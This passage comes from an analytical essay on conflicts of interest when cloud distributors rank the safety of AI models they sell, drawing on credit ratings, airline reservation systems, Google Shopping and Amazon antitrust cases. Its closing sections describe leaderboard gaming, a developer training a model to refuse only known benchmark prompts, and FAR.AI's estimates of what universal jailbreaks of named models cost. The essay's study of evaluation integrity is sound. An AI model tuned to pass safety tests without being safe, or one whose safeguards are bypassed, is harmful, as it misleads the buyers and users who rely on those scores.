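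The finding is disputed, however. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no evidence that it inflated ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Competition also had a different effect in insurance. According to Jeon and Lovo, when S&P began rating insurers, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, which had previously been the only agency in that market.

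### An agency that investors paid

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charged investors instead of issuers for its ratings. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. The data include about 12,000 observations of 588 firms from July 1999 to the end of 2011, according to a CFA Institute summary (2014).

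To measure risk independently of both agencies, Xia used a standard model to estimate each firm's chance of default. S&P's ratings followed this estimate only weakly before Egan-Jones arrived, but were three times more responsive to changes in it afterwards. The market also reacted more negatively in the three days around an S&P downgrade than it had before, which suggests that downgrades now gave investors more new information. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

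S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If it had simply been copying useful information, it should have responded to higher ratings too. Xia concluded that S&P had become more worried about its reputation.

Fitch and Egan-Jones affected different parts of the reputation inequality. Fitch's grades averaged 0.2 notches higher than those of Moody's and S&P for the same bonds, and issuers could take their business there, so its growth gave the older agencies an immediate reason to grade more generously. Its growth also threatened their future profits, so they had less to lose from a damaged reputation. And Fitch had little to gain by pointing out that a competitor's grade was too high, since it wanted business from the same issuers.

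Issuers didn't pay Egan-Jones, so it could not win their fees with generous ratings. When it published a lower grade than S&P, it gave investors a reason to question S&P's grade while there was still time to act. This made lenient ratings more likely to be discovered without making them more profitable.

Ratings paid for by investors are not necessarily better, however. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investors' own preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. Egan-Jones may have improved S&P's work mainly because its interests were different, even though its own ratings were no better.

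### What a distributor risks

Jeon and Lovo report that Moody's earned 78% of its revenue from ratings in 2007, so it depended far more on the credibility of its grades than Microsoft does on the credibility of its leaderboard. Almost nine-tenths of Microsoft's revenue comes from customers other than OpenAI, which makes its position look safer in the model by Mathis and colleagues, but that income restrains Microsoft only if those customers would spend less with it over a misleading ranking. A company that stopped believing the leaderboard could keep its email, databases and Windows licences, and could still buy models through Foundry while choosing them some other way.

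Changing clouds is a much bigger step, because the customer would have to move its data, adapt its software and retrain staff. It could instead stay and ignore the ranking. Switching is easier for a business that uses a cloud only to reach Claude, since all three large distributors sell it. But Microsoft's ranking matters less to such a customer, because it has already chosen its model.

The rating agencies' history is also a reason not to assume a heavy penalty. All three rated the energy company Enron investment grade until a few days before its bankruptcy in 2001, yet their combined rating revenue grew by about 17% a year between 1998 and 2005. They also remained very powerful after the 2008 crisis. Regulations that relied on ratings kept up demand, a protection that Microsoft's leaderboard lacks, and investors may have seen Enron as an honest mistake. Even so, public failures hurt the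 agencies much less than the reputation argument would suggest.

A safety ranking may be wrong for a long time before anyone using the models notices. Becker and Milbourn explain that rating agencies first rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before they mature, so investors are slow to learn how good a rating was. They contrast this with stock analysts' short-term forecasts, which investors can soon check, and cite a study by Hong and Kacperczyk in which competition improved the analysts' work. AI models have much shorter lives than bonds, but a customer sees few of the events that would expose a bad ranking.

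Suppose a company's chatbot receives 50 plainly harmful requests a month. The distributor measured the model's failure rate at 5%, but the true rate for these requests is 8%. The company would expect four harmful answers a month instead of two or three. It would need to check about 480 requests, nearly ten months' worth, to have an 80% chance of telling the two rates apart at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer might well have replaced the model by then.

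Even a serious incident would be hard to trace to the ranking. Bolton and colleagues assumed that investors can always tell after a default whether the rating agency lied, which they admitted was somewhat extreme. With a chatbot, the cause could be the model, the customer's instructions to it, a document it had read or a guardrail that someone had switched off. The safest model in the catalogue will still sometimes give a harmful answer, so one bad answer can't show that the ranking was wrong. Microsoft could also point out that it advises customers to run their own safety tests.

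Outsiders who test models themselves can find problems much sooner than customers can. Independent AI rankings could therefore do for safety scores what Egan-Jones did for S&P's ratings, provided that they test the same versions of the same models and that buyers see both results. Someone also has to pay for the testing. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) used an economic model to show that investor-paid agencies never come to dominate, partly because other investors benefit from their ratings without paying. The original agencies faced this problem in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying helped push them towards charging issuers, and a ranking on a web page is even easier to share than a photocopy.

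If Amazon and Google also published safety rankings, the effect would depend on whose business they were competing for. They might behave like Fitch if developers could reward the most flattering ranking, for instance by launching new models first on that distributor's cloud. They would be more like Egan-Jones if they won customers by exposing each other's mistakes. Amazon would have a good reason to publish evidence that Microsoft had overrated its own Phi models, but less reason to do so for OpenAI's models because, like Microsoft, it owns part of OpenAI. If Microsoft ranked a small developer's model too low, Amazon would gain little from correcting the error unless it sold that model itself.

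## Rulings on companies that rank their own products

Regulators and courts may step in when reputation and competition don't stop a company from tilting a ranking in its own favor. They have done so since the 1980s, when U.S. airlines owned the computer systems that travel agents used to compare flights.

### Airline reservation systems

In 1976 United and American Airlines began installing terminals for their reservation systems, Apollo and Sabre, in travel agencies. An agent typed in a route and a time, and the system listed flights from many airlines. Thomas Petzinger's history of the industry, *Hard Landing* (1995), describes a study in which American found that agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time.

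American at first exploited this by adjusting how much its formula counted factors such as journey time and plane changes. Later it went further. Soon after the low-fare airline New York Air started flying between New York and Detroit in 1981, its flights dropped to the bottom of Sabre's screen, and it went from eight flights a day on the route to none. In 1983 American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of its flights was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place".

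In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, barred airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to decide the order of flights and required them to apply the same criteria to every airline. United challenged the rules and lost. A federal appeals court held in 1985 that the Board could act against a practice before it became serious enough to break antitrust law.

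The rules also entitled anyone to ask how a system ordered its flights and how much weight it gave each criterion. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) discusses this provision as an early transparency rule for algorithms. No such rule applies to Microsoft's safety leaderboard, and Microsoft has not published the weights it gives to the three groups of prompts.

The owners still chose the criteria. Suppose a system gives each trip one point for every minute of travel and every minute between the requested and actual departure times, then lists the lowest totals first. A trip on a single airline leaves 20 minutes after the requested time and takes 330 minutes, for 350 points. A trip with a change of airlines leaves 10 minutes after the requested time and takes 310 minutes, for 320 points, so it comes first. If the system adds 60 points for changing airlines, the second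 trip's total rises to 380 and the single-airline trip comes first.

The penalty for changing airlines doesn't single out any carrier, and it is easy to defend because passengers who change airlines may have more trouble with baggage or missed connections. But it also favours airlines with large networks, such as American and United, which can carry more passengers for their whole trip. In 1997, 13 years after open favouritism was banned, the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, required each reservation system to offer at least one display without this penalty.

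Airlines gradually gave up their computer reservation systems. American sold part of Sabre to the public in 1996 and distributed the rest to its shareholders in 2000, and by mid-2003 no US airline owned a major system. The Department of Transportation let most of its rules on the systems expire in January 2004 and the ban on biased displays six months later. It reasoned that the airlines no longer controlled the systems and could also sell tickets online.

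A company can have reasons to tilt a ranking even when it has no stake in the companies it ranks. In January 2011 Sabre moved American's flights down its listings during a dispute over how American distributed its tickets, and American went to court to stop it. Sabre owned no airline, but demoting the flights gave it leverage over a supplier. A distributor without shares in any developer could use a safety ranking the same way when negotiating fees. The Department returned to the subject in 2016 with a narrower rule that prohibited airlines and ticket agents from favouring particular airlines in their displays without disclosing it.

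### Google Shopping

Price-comparison sites collect offers from many shops and usually earn money when a user clicks through to a shop. Google runs one, now called Google Shopping, and also runs the search engine through which many people find competing comparison sites. In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, found that Google had used its dominance in search to give its own service an illegal advantage. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion.

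The Commission objected to two practices, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Not the result Google was searching for following expensive EC shopping spree*. Google placed its own service prominently, at the top of the results page or on the right-hand side. It also demoted competing services with ranking criteria that it did not apply to its own. According to the Commission's announcement, quoted in Wordtracker's *Google fined $2.75 billion for giving an illegal advantage*, even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average only on page four.

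The Commission reported that the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, while the first result on the second page received about 1%. A high result might attract clicks simply because it is more relevant, so the Commission also relied on evidence of what happened when the same result moved. When the top result dropped to third place, it lost about half its clicks.

The Commission then looked at what had happened to traffic.

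| Country | Growth in visits to Google's service | Sudden fall at some competing sites after demotion |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45-fold | 85% |
| Germany | 35-fold | up to 92% |
| Netherlands | 29-fold | not given |
| France | 19-fold | 80% |
| Spain | 17-fold | not given |
| Italy | 14-fold | not given |

The growth figures are less informative than they look. They start when the practice began in each country (January 2008 in Britain and May 2011 in Italy), so the British figure covers over three years more than the Italian one. Google's service also began from a low base and might have grown anyway. The sudden falls are better evidence because they followed particular changes to the ranking, although the Commission chose which sites to cite.

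Google's general counsel argued in *The European Commission decision on online shopping* (Walker, 2017) that the company had improved its product. He wrote that people usually prefer links straight to a product over links to another site where they must search again. On this view, Google's shopping results were a better form of advertising, and comparison sites lost visitors because they added a step.

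Project DISCO's *The Google Shopping Decision* also criticizes the ruling, arguing that there was no evidence Google deliberately demoted individual competitors and that a company should be free to decide its own ranking formula. The site belongs to a trade association whose members include Google. The article may be right about intent, but the Commission based its decision on the ranking criteria and their effects. That matters for AI rankings, which could easily become biased without anyone intending it.

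Google appealed to the General Court of the European Union, which upheld the fine and most of the decision in its *Judgment of the General Court* of November 2021. The court annulled only the finding that Google's conduct had also harmed competition in general search. The judges considered it abnormal for a general search engine to favour its own results, because its value to users depends on being open to results from elsewhere. A similar argument applies to a distributor that presents its marketplace as neutral between developers.

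The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) dismissed Google's final appeal in the Google Shopping case in September 2024. According to Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping*, the court said that favouring one's own products is not generally unlawful. It becomes an abuse when a dominant company does it through conduct that can restrict competition and that falls outside "competition on the merits" (for example, competing through better products or lower prices).

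The court relied on particular features of the market: comparison sites depended on traffic from Google, users concentrated on the first few results, and the sites could not effectively replace the visitors they lost. The law firm ADVANT Beiten, in *The implications of the GoogleShopping judgement*, concluded that it is hard to infer clear guidelines for future cases. A company that ranks AI models therefore can't tell from the judgment how much favouritism is allowed.

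The case also took nearly fourteen years, from the opening of the Commission's investigation in November 2010 to its win in the last appeal. The Commission took almost seven of those years to reach its decision. An AI developer that complained about how a distributor ranked its model would have replaced that model long before such a case ended.

### Amazon's cases

Amazon's online shop raises a similar issue. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon chooses one offer as the featured offer, which shoppers get when they press the main purchase button. Amazon often competes for that position itself. It also sells storage and delivery to the other sellers through Fulfilment by Amazon.

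In December 2021 Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion for reserving advantages for sellers who used its delivery service. The most important advantage was the Prime label, which made an offer more visible and more likely to become the featured one. After Amazon appealed, an administrative court upheld the finding but rejected a 50% increase the authority had applied, which reduced the fine to about €752 million.

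In the Italian case, Amazon gave independent sellers better treatment because they bought another of its services. AI distributors are in a comparable position, since they sell computing power to some of the developers they rank. If a distributor ranked a developer higher in return for a computing contract, the Italian decision would be a closer precedent than Google Shopping.

The European Commission investigated similar practices and settled with Amazon in December 2022. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer beside it when the two differed enough in price or delivery. The promises bind Amazon for either five or seven years, and an independent trustee monitors them. The Commission made no finding that Amazon had broken the law.

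The second offer is a remedy that doesn't require anyone to work out which seller deserves the top place. A regulator could similarly ask Microsoft to show a model's result on another safety test next to its HarmBench score. Buyers would then see when the results differ, as Cisco's did between single prompts and longer conversations.

In the United States, the FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. The complaint alleges that Amazon favors its own products in search results over others that it knows are better, but most of it concerns penalties for sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pressure on sellers to use Amazon's delivery service. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed in 2024 and set the trial for February 2027. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2025 resolved a separate case about how it enrolled customers in Prime.

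### Measuring favouritism in Amazon's search results

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) tried to measure how Amazon treats its own brands. They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. The researchers then compared the positions of Amazon's brands, such as Amazon Basics, with those of products that were similar in observable ways.

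"Self-Preferencing at Amazon: Evidence from Search Rankings" found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than comparable products. The extra prominence they received was 30% to 60% of what sellers get by paying for a sponsored listing. For example, if sponsorship moved a product up ten places, being an Amazon brand would move it up three to six.

An earlier investigation by the news organisation The Markup found similar evidence. *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (Jeffries and Yin, 2021) examined the results of about 3,500 popular searches. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively on its site made up about 6% of the products in the sample but appeared first about 20% of the time. Amazon replied that many of these top listings were promotional placements, not search results.

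The Markup's comparison is simpler but weaker, since Amazon's brands might deserve more than their share of top places. Farronato and colleagues addressed this by comparing similar products, but they could compare them only on the characteristics they observed. Amazon also knows how often shoppers buy a product after seeing it and how often they return it. If its own brands do unusually well on such measures, quality could explain part of their advantage.

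Researchers can't apply this method directly to safety rankings, because it relies on comparing many products across many searches, and each AI model has only one place on Microsoft's leaderboard at any time. But safety researchers can measure safety by running both models on another set of harmful prompts, while Farronato and colleagues had to infer a product's quality from things like customer ratings.

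### When favouring one's own products helps buyers

A company may promote its own product because it is better or cheaper, or because it works with the company's other services in a way that outside products can't match. Someone who searches for a restaurant usually wants a map, and Google can show one without sending the user to another website. A rule that treated every such feature as favouritism could make the search engine worse.

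The FTC closed its investigation of Google's search results in January 2013, and all five commissioners agreed not to bring a case. They found that Google could plausibly justify its changes as improvements for users, even where the changes had hurt individual competitors. The European Commission, which was investigating much the same conduct at the time, reached the opposite conclusion four years later.

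*Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2016), an experiment by Luca, Wu and colleagues, casts doubt on part of Google's defence. The researchers showed some people a box of local results that contained only Google's own content, and showed others a box with the results that Google's ordinary ranking would have selected from across the web. People were about 40% more likely to engage with the second version. Several of the researchers worked for Yelp, a review site that competes with Google and had complained about it to regulators. The experiment covered only local searches, so it doesn't settle whether people were better off with Google's shopping or flight results.

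Farronato and colleagues later ran a field experiment in which their extension hid Amazon's brands from some shoppers. Those shoppers mostly switched to similar products. They evidently had good alternatives, so promoting Amazon's brands probably did them little harm, and ranking those brands lower would probably not have hurt them much either. This kind of favouritism may mainly hurt competing sellers.

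The usual defence is harder to make for safety rankings. Placing Google's map at the top can help a user because the map is useful in itself. A safety rank is useful only as information about how models behave, and being cheap or working well with Azure does not make a model less likely to answer a harmful request. Microsoft could legitimately promote its Phi models for those advantages in a list of recommended models, but a list ordered by safety would be wrong if the same advantages raised their position.

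### Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act

After the long Google Shopping case, the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which doesn't require regulators to prove harm in each market. It applies to gatekeepers, very large companies that the Commission designates because businesses depend on one of their services to reach customers. These services, called core platform services, include search engines, online marketplaces and cloud computing.

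Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires the gatekeeper to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to the ranking. The Commission doesn't have to show that the gatekeeper is dominant or that anyone lost traffic, and the gatekeeper can't defend itself by arguing that the favouritism makes its service more efficient.

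Google had to comply with Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act from 7 March 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against it 18 days later. Google maintained throughout that its existing measures were enough, and reported a year later that it had not changed them. On 23 July 2026 the Commission decided, in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), that Google Search was breaking Article 6(5) by favouring Google's own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

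The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026). The law allows up to 10% for a first breach. The Commission also fined Google over its app store on the same day, bringing the total to €890 million (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The search decision did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its results (Rijo, 2026).

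The decision gave Google 60 days to comply or risk further payments of up to 5% of its global revenue, as Rao (2026) reported in *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*. Google replied that its own detailed results let users book travel directly without paying fees to intermediaries, and that booking rates had fallen significantly where it had removed such results to satisfy the Commission. If independent figures confirm this, the rule has hurt some hotels and airlines, although some of their lost bookings may have gone to intermediaries.

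The proceeding took 28 months, about a third as long as the Commission needed to reach its Google Shopping decision. That is a large improvement for search companies but still slow for an AI developer.

### The weaker position in US law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 6(5). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved one, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. A complaint about favouritism must therefore usually rely on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means.

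Under that law, a complainant must show that the company has monopoly power and used the ranking to exclude competitors in a way that harmed competition. American courts are reluctant to make even a monopolist help its rivals, and the Supreme Court reinforced this position in *Trinko* in 2004. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed a claim by a group of states that Google had designed its results page to disadvantage specialised search sites such as Yelp, because he found too little evidence of harm to competition. He let other claims go to trial, and Google lost on some of them in 2024.

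The airline rules avoided these obstacles because Congress had given the Civil Aeronautics Board a separate power over unfair practices in air travel. No American agency has a similar power over cloud services or AI models. The FTC can act against unfair competition in general, but it closed its Google investigation without using that power against the company's search rankings.

In January 2025, FTC staff reported on three partnerships between AI distributors and developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

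The staff were concerned that these deals could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled workers, make it costly for developers to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. A distributor could use such information to influence a ranking, for example by scheduling the next round of tests just after a partner's planned release of a safer version of its model.

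### Are the cloud services dominant or designated?

The EU competition rule that the Commission used in Google Shopping applies only to dominant companies. Google's share of general search was above 90% in most European countries, according to Mondaq. No cloud company has a share close to that. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud services. The European Commission said in its 2009 guidance that dominance was unlikely with a market share below 40%.

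A complainant could argue for a narrower market. A business that has put all its data and software on Azure may have little practical choice but to buy models through Foundry, and a developer may struggle to reach those customers any other way. But Claude is available on all three big clouds and directly from Anthropic, so this argument would probably work better for a small developer than for a leading one.

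The DMA offers a way around this difficulty because it does not require a gatekeeper to be dominant. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure. On 25 June 2026, in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, it announced its preliminary view that both should be designated as gatekeepers. Neither meets the law's usual thresholds for size and user numbers, so the Commission relied on their long-standing lead and the cost of switching. It also cited their AI tools and partnerships, which it said had become decisive when customers choose a cloud.

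Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, described a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to confirm this view. Amazon has objected that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, reported that the decision was still outstanding on 6 December, though two unnamed sources had told Reuters that the designations would go ahead. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. Google's cloud service is not part of the investigation.

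Designation might still not bring a safety leaderboard under Article 6(5), because of how the DMA defines ranking. The definition covers search engine results and prominence in online marketplaces, social networks, video-sharing services and virtual assistants, but not cloud computing. Foundry's catalogue may not count as an online marketplace, even though it looks like one, because the DMA takes its definition of that term from an earlier law about platforms on which businesses sell to *consumers*, and Foundry mainly sells to other businesses.

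Read literally, then, the DMA would let Microsoft rank models in Foundry as it liked even if it became a gatekeeper for Azure. The Commission might interpret the law more broadly, and it can extend some obligations to other services without new legislation. It is conducting a third investigation into whether the DMA's current obligations deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud sector. A developer worried about rankings would have good reason to raise this gap in that investigation.

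### Does a minority stake make a model the distributor's own?

If Article 6(5) did apply, it would clearly cover Microsoft's Phi models and Amazon's Nova models. It is less clear whether it would cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The DMA treats two companies as one business when one controls the other, meaning it can exercise decisive influence over the other company. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so those shares do not give them decisive influence. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

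A ban limited to companies that a gatekeeper controls would not cover Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Justice Harlan wanted to close this kind of gap in the 1909 railway case.

Another reading of Article 6(5) could cover OpenAI's models, because the article refers to products that the gatekeeper *offers*, which need not be products it makes. Amazon's dispute over featured offers largely concerned goods that Amazon resold but other companies had made. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models itself, under its own terms, but lists Claude as a partner's product that Anthropic operates. By analogy, OpenAI's models would be Microsoft's own offers and Claude would be a third party's, regardless of who owns shares in either developer. No court has considered this argument.

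The requirement for fair and non-discriminatory conditions doesn't mention ownership. If Microsoft ranked OpenAI's model above Mistral's because it had invested in OpenAI, Mistral could argue that the conditions were unfair even if OpenAI counted as a separate company. EU competition law also prohibits a dominant company from discriminating between its trading partners, but Mistral would first have to prove that Microsoft was dominant.

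American courts have long recognised in merger cases that a minority shareholding can distort commercial decisions. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23% stake in General Motors, which had helped it become the carmaker's main supplier of paint and fabric. A similar case today would challenge an AI distributor's investment in a model developer. The court could consider the distributor's rankings as evidence of harm, but it would not decide whether they were fair.

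### Does a low safety rank count as worse treatment?

Equal treatment requires a distributor to judge every model in the same way, but a model can still rank low because it is less safe. A complaint would have to identify something the distributor did differently for its own model or a partner's.

In Google Shopping, the Commission had evidence that Google exempted its own service from the criteria that demoted competitors. As far as anyone knows, Microsoft runs the same HarmBench prompts on every model it ranks. The closest equivalent to Google's exemption would be omitting a bad result or timing a retest to help its own models or OpenAI's. Microsoft's internal records would show whether it had done either.

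If Microsoft chose a safety benchmark that favored its own interests, the choice would resemble the airlines' ranking penalty for itineraries that changed carriers. Microsoft would apply the benchmark equally to every developer and could give a respectable reason for choosing it, so a ban on using a developer's identity would not prevent the choice. Airline regulators could see how the penalty affected different networks, and they eventually required an additional display. A regulator comparing safety benchmarks would also have to decide which harms matter most.

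A developer would also need evidence that the leaderboard affects sales. Google's results page had an obvious effect on traffic, which the Commission could measure across billions of searches. For a safety leaderboard, only the distributor knows how many customers open it and what they buy afterwards. A low safety rank might hardly affect sales of a general-purpose model but stop hospitals and banks from considering another model. Without the distributor's figures, a developer could show that its rank was unfair but still be unable to show that it affected sales.

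### Misleading claims of independence

Under consumer-protection law, the test is instead whether a company misled customers, so a small company can break the law as easily as a dominant one. In 2017 the FTC settled a case against two brothers who sold trampolines online. They had also run review websites with names such as Trampoline Safety of America, which they presented as independent and used to recommend their own trampolines as the safest.

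The FTC turned this principle into a general rule in August 2024, effective that October. The rule prohibits a business from falsely presenting a website or organisation it controls as an independent reviewer of a category of products that includes any it makes or sells. A company can face penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation.

That wording fits a distributor better than Article 6(5) does. Microsoft operates the leaderboard and sells the models on it, so nobody would have to establish whether OpenAI counts as part of Microsoft. But the rule prohibits only a false impression of independence, and most buyers will realise that Microsoft made the leaderboard, because it appears under Microsoft's name in Microsoft's own shop. The rule would matter much more if a distributor moved its ranking to a separate institute with a neutral name and kept control of it.

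In 2020 the comparison site LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had described its student loan rankings as objective while selling higher positions to lenders. Microsoft describes its benchmark results as "objective, measurable data" and its marketplace as an "agnostic platform". Those descriptions could be deceptive in the same way if Microsoft had adjusted the ranking to suit its investments. The FTC had evidence that lenders paid LendEDU for position, but there is no comparable evidence against Microsoft.

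Microsoft might also mislead buyers by not disclosing its shareholdings. The FTC's guides on endorsements, last revised in 2023, advise reviewers to disclose a financial link to a seller when customers would not expect the link and knowing about it could affect how much they trust the review. Customers expect Microsoft to profit from what it sells, but some may not know that it owns about a quarter of one of the developers it ranks. The guides are not binding, and the FTC has not applied them to a ranking of AI models. A sentence on the leaderboard about Microsoft's shareholdings would remove most of the legal risk, but not the conflict of interest.

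## Evidence of bias in AI model rankings

No one appears to have shown publicly that a distributor biased a safety ranking in favour of a developer it partly owns. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders can't easily see Microsoft's scores or find out which results it has left out.

Researchers have studied rankings of general ability more closely and found serious distortions. In the best-documented case, the operators of a leaderboard gave some developers better access than others, although they sold no models of their own.

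### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores that allow for the strength of each opponent. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

*chance that the higher-scoring model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))*

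A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and a 16-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers. It found that an unstated policy let a few developers test many versions of a model privately, publish the best one's score and withdraw the rest. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. In one month before it launched Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions.

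Some of the benefit is luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each collects 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the highest-scoring copy would on average be rated about 16 points too high.

Real versions also differ in quality. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best-looking of the 27 would seem about 43 points better than average. Roughly 37 of those points would reflect a real difference in quality, and 6 would be luck. Fresh votes after the launch would remove the 6 points, but the developer would keep the other 37 because it had found the version voters liked best.

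The leaderboard's operators defended the practice, replying that any developer could submit more models for testing, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. If every developer had known about private testing, most of the 37 points would reflect ordinary product development. But Singh and colleagues report that the operators told only some developers about it. The researchers learned of it only after asking why one of their own models appeared in so few contests.

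Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome too, as they acknowledge in the study. Much of their evidence comes from public records of the contests, which others can check.

Besides private testing, some developers had the advantage of receiving more data from Arena contests, which shows what people ask and which answers they prefer. Google received an estimated 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) received 29.7% combined. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers interpret such gains as adapting to the leaderboard more than improving generally.

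The published score could also come from a different model than the one customers received. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators later tested the version Meta released, it ranked around 32nd.

Private testing would matter less on Microsoft's leaderboard. Every developer can practise on HarmBench because it is public, and every version faces the same prompts, so there is less luck to exploit. A developer could still keep the version that did best on those prompts, though its advantage might not carry over to others. The concern about withdrawn scores applies more directly to Microsoft. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard permanently publish every result once a developer submits a model, and Microsoft has not committed to doing so.

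The Arena's operators are not known to have owned shares in Meta or the other favoured developers. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems grew as the operators made one concession after another to large developers. A distributor depends on large developers much more than an academic project did, so it could make similar concessions even if its investment staff never spoke to the people running the tests.

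### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer can also gain by paying for the benchmark used to test its model. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

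OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, a lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had tested another version of the model, allowed it more computing time and used an earlier set of problems. Any of these could explain much of the gap. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers.

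As a safeguard, Epoch withheld about 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the rest. This check can catch only crude cheating. If a model solved 35% of the 250 problems OpenAI could see and 25% of the 50 hidden ones, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 13 points.

A developer could do the equivalent in a safety test by seeing the harmful prompts in advance and training its model to refuse those and little else. Every developer has had that opportunity with HarmBench, which makes all the scores less trustworthy but gives OpenAI no special advantage over Mistral or Anthropic.

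### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a training-data company that also ranks AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Scale's rankings include tests of safety and honesty as well as ability.

Here a developer owns part of the ranker, the reverse of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. This is the closest AI equivalent of Berkshire Hathaway's holding in Moody's. Like Moody's, Scale has a reason to avoid embarrassing a large shareholder.

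Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale after Scale's deal with Meta. They seem to have worried that Meta might learn about their plans from the training data they ordered. That is a reason not to trust an owner with customers' secrets, but it isn't evidence about the rankings. A proper test would check whether Meta's models rose on Scale's leaderboards relative to other leaderboards after June 2025. Meta has released few major models since then, so the test would detect only a large bias.

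### FAR.AI's estimate of what an attack costs

Several organisations outside the big cloud companies published safety rankings in the second half of 2026. These rankings could provide the independent scores needed to check Microsoft, although they measure different things and the organisations have their own interests.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, launched its ranking in July with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The ranking estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get past a model's safeguards. An attack counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The testers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions.

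Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted FAR.AI's attacks, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal attack on either would probably cost more than $14,000. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. Finding an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

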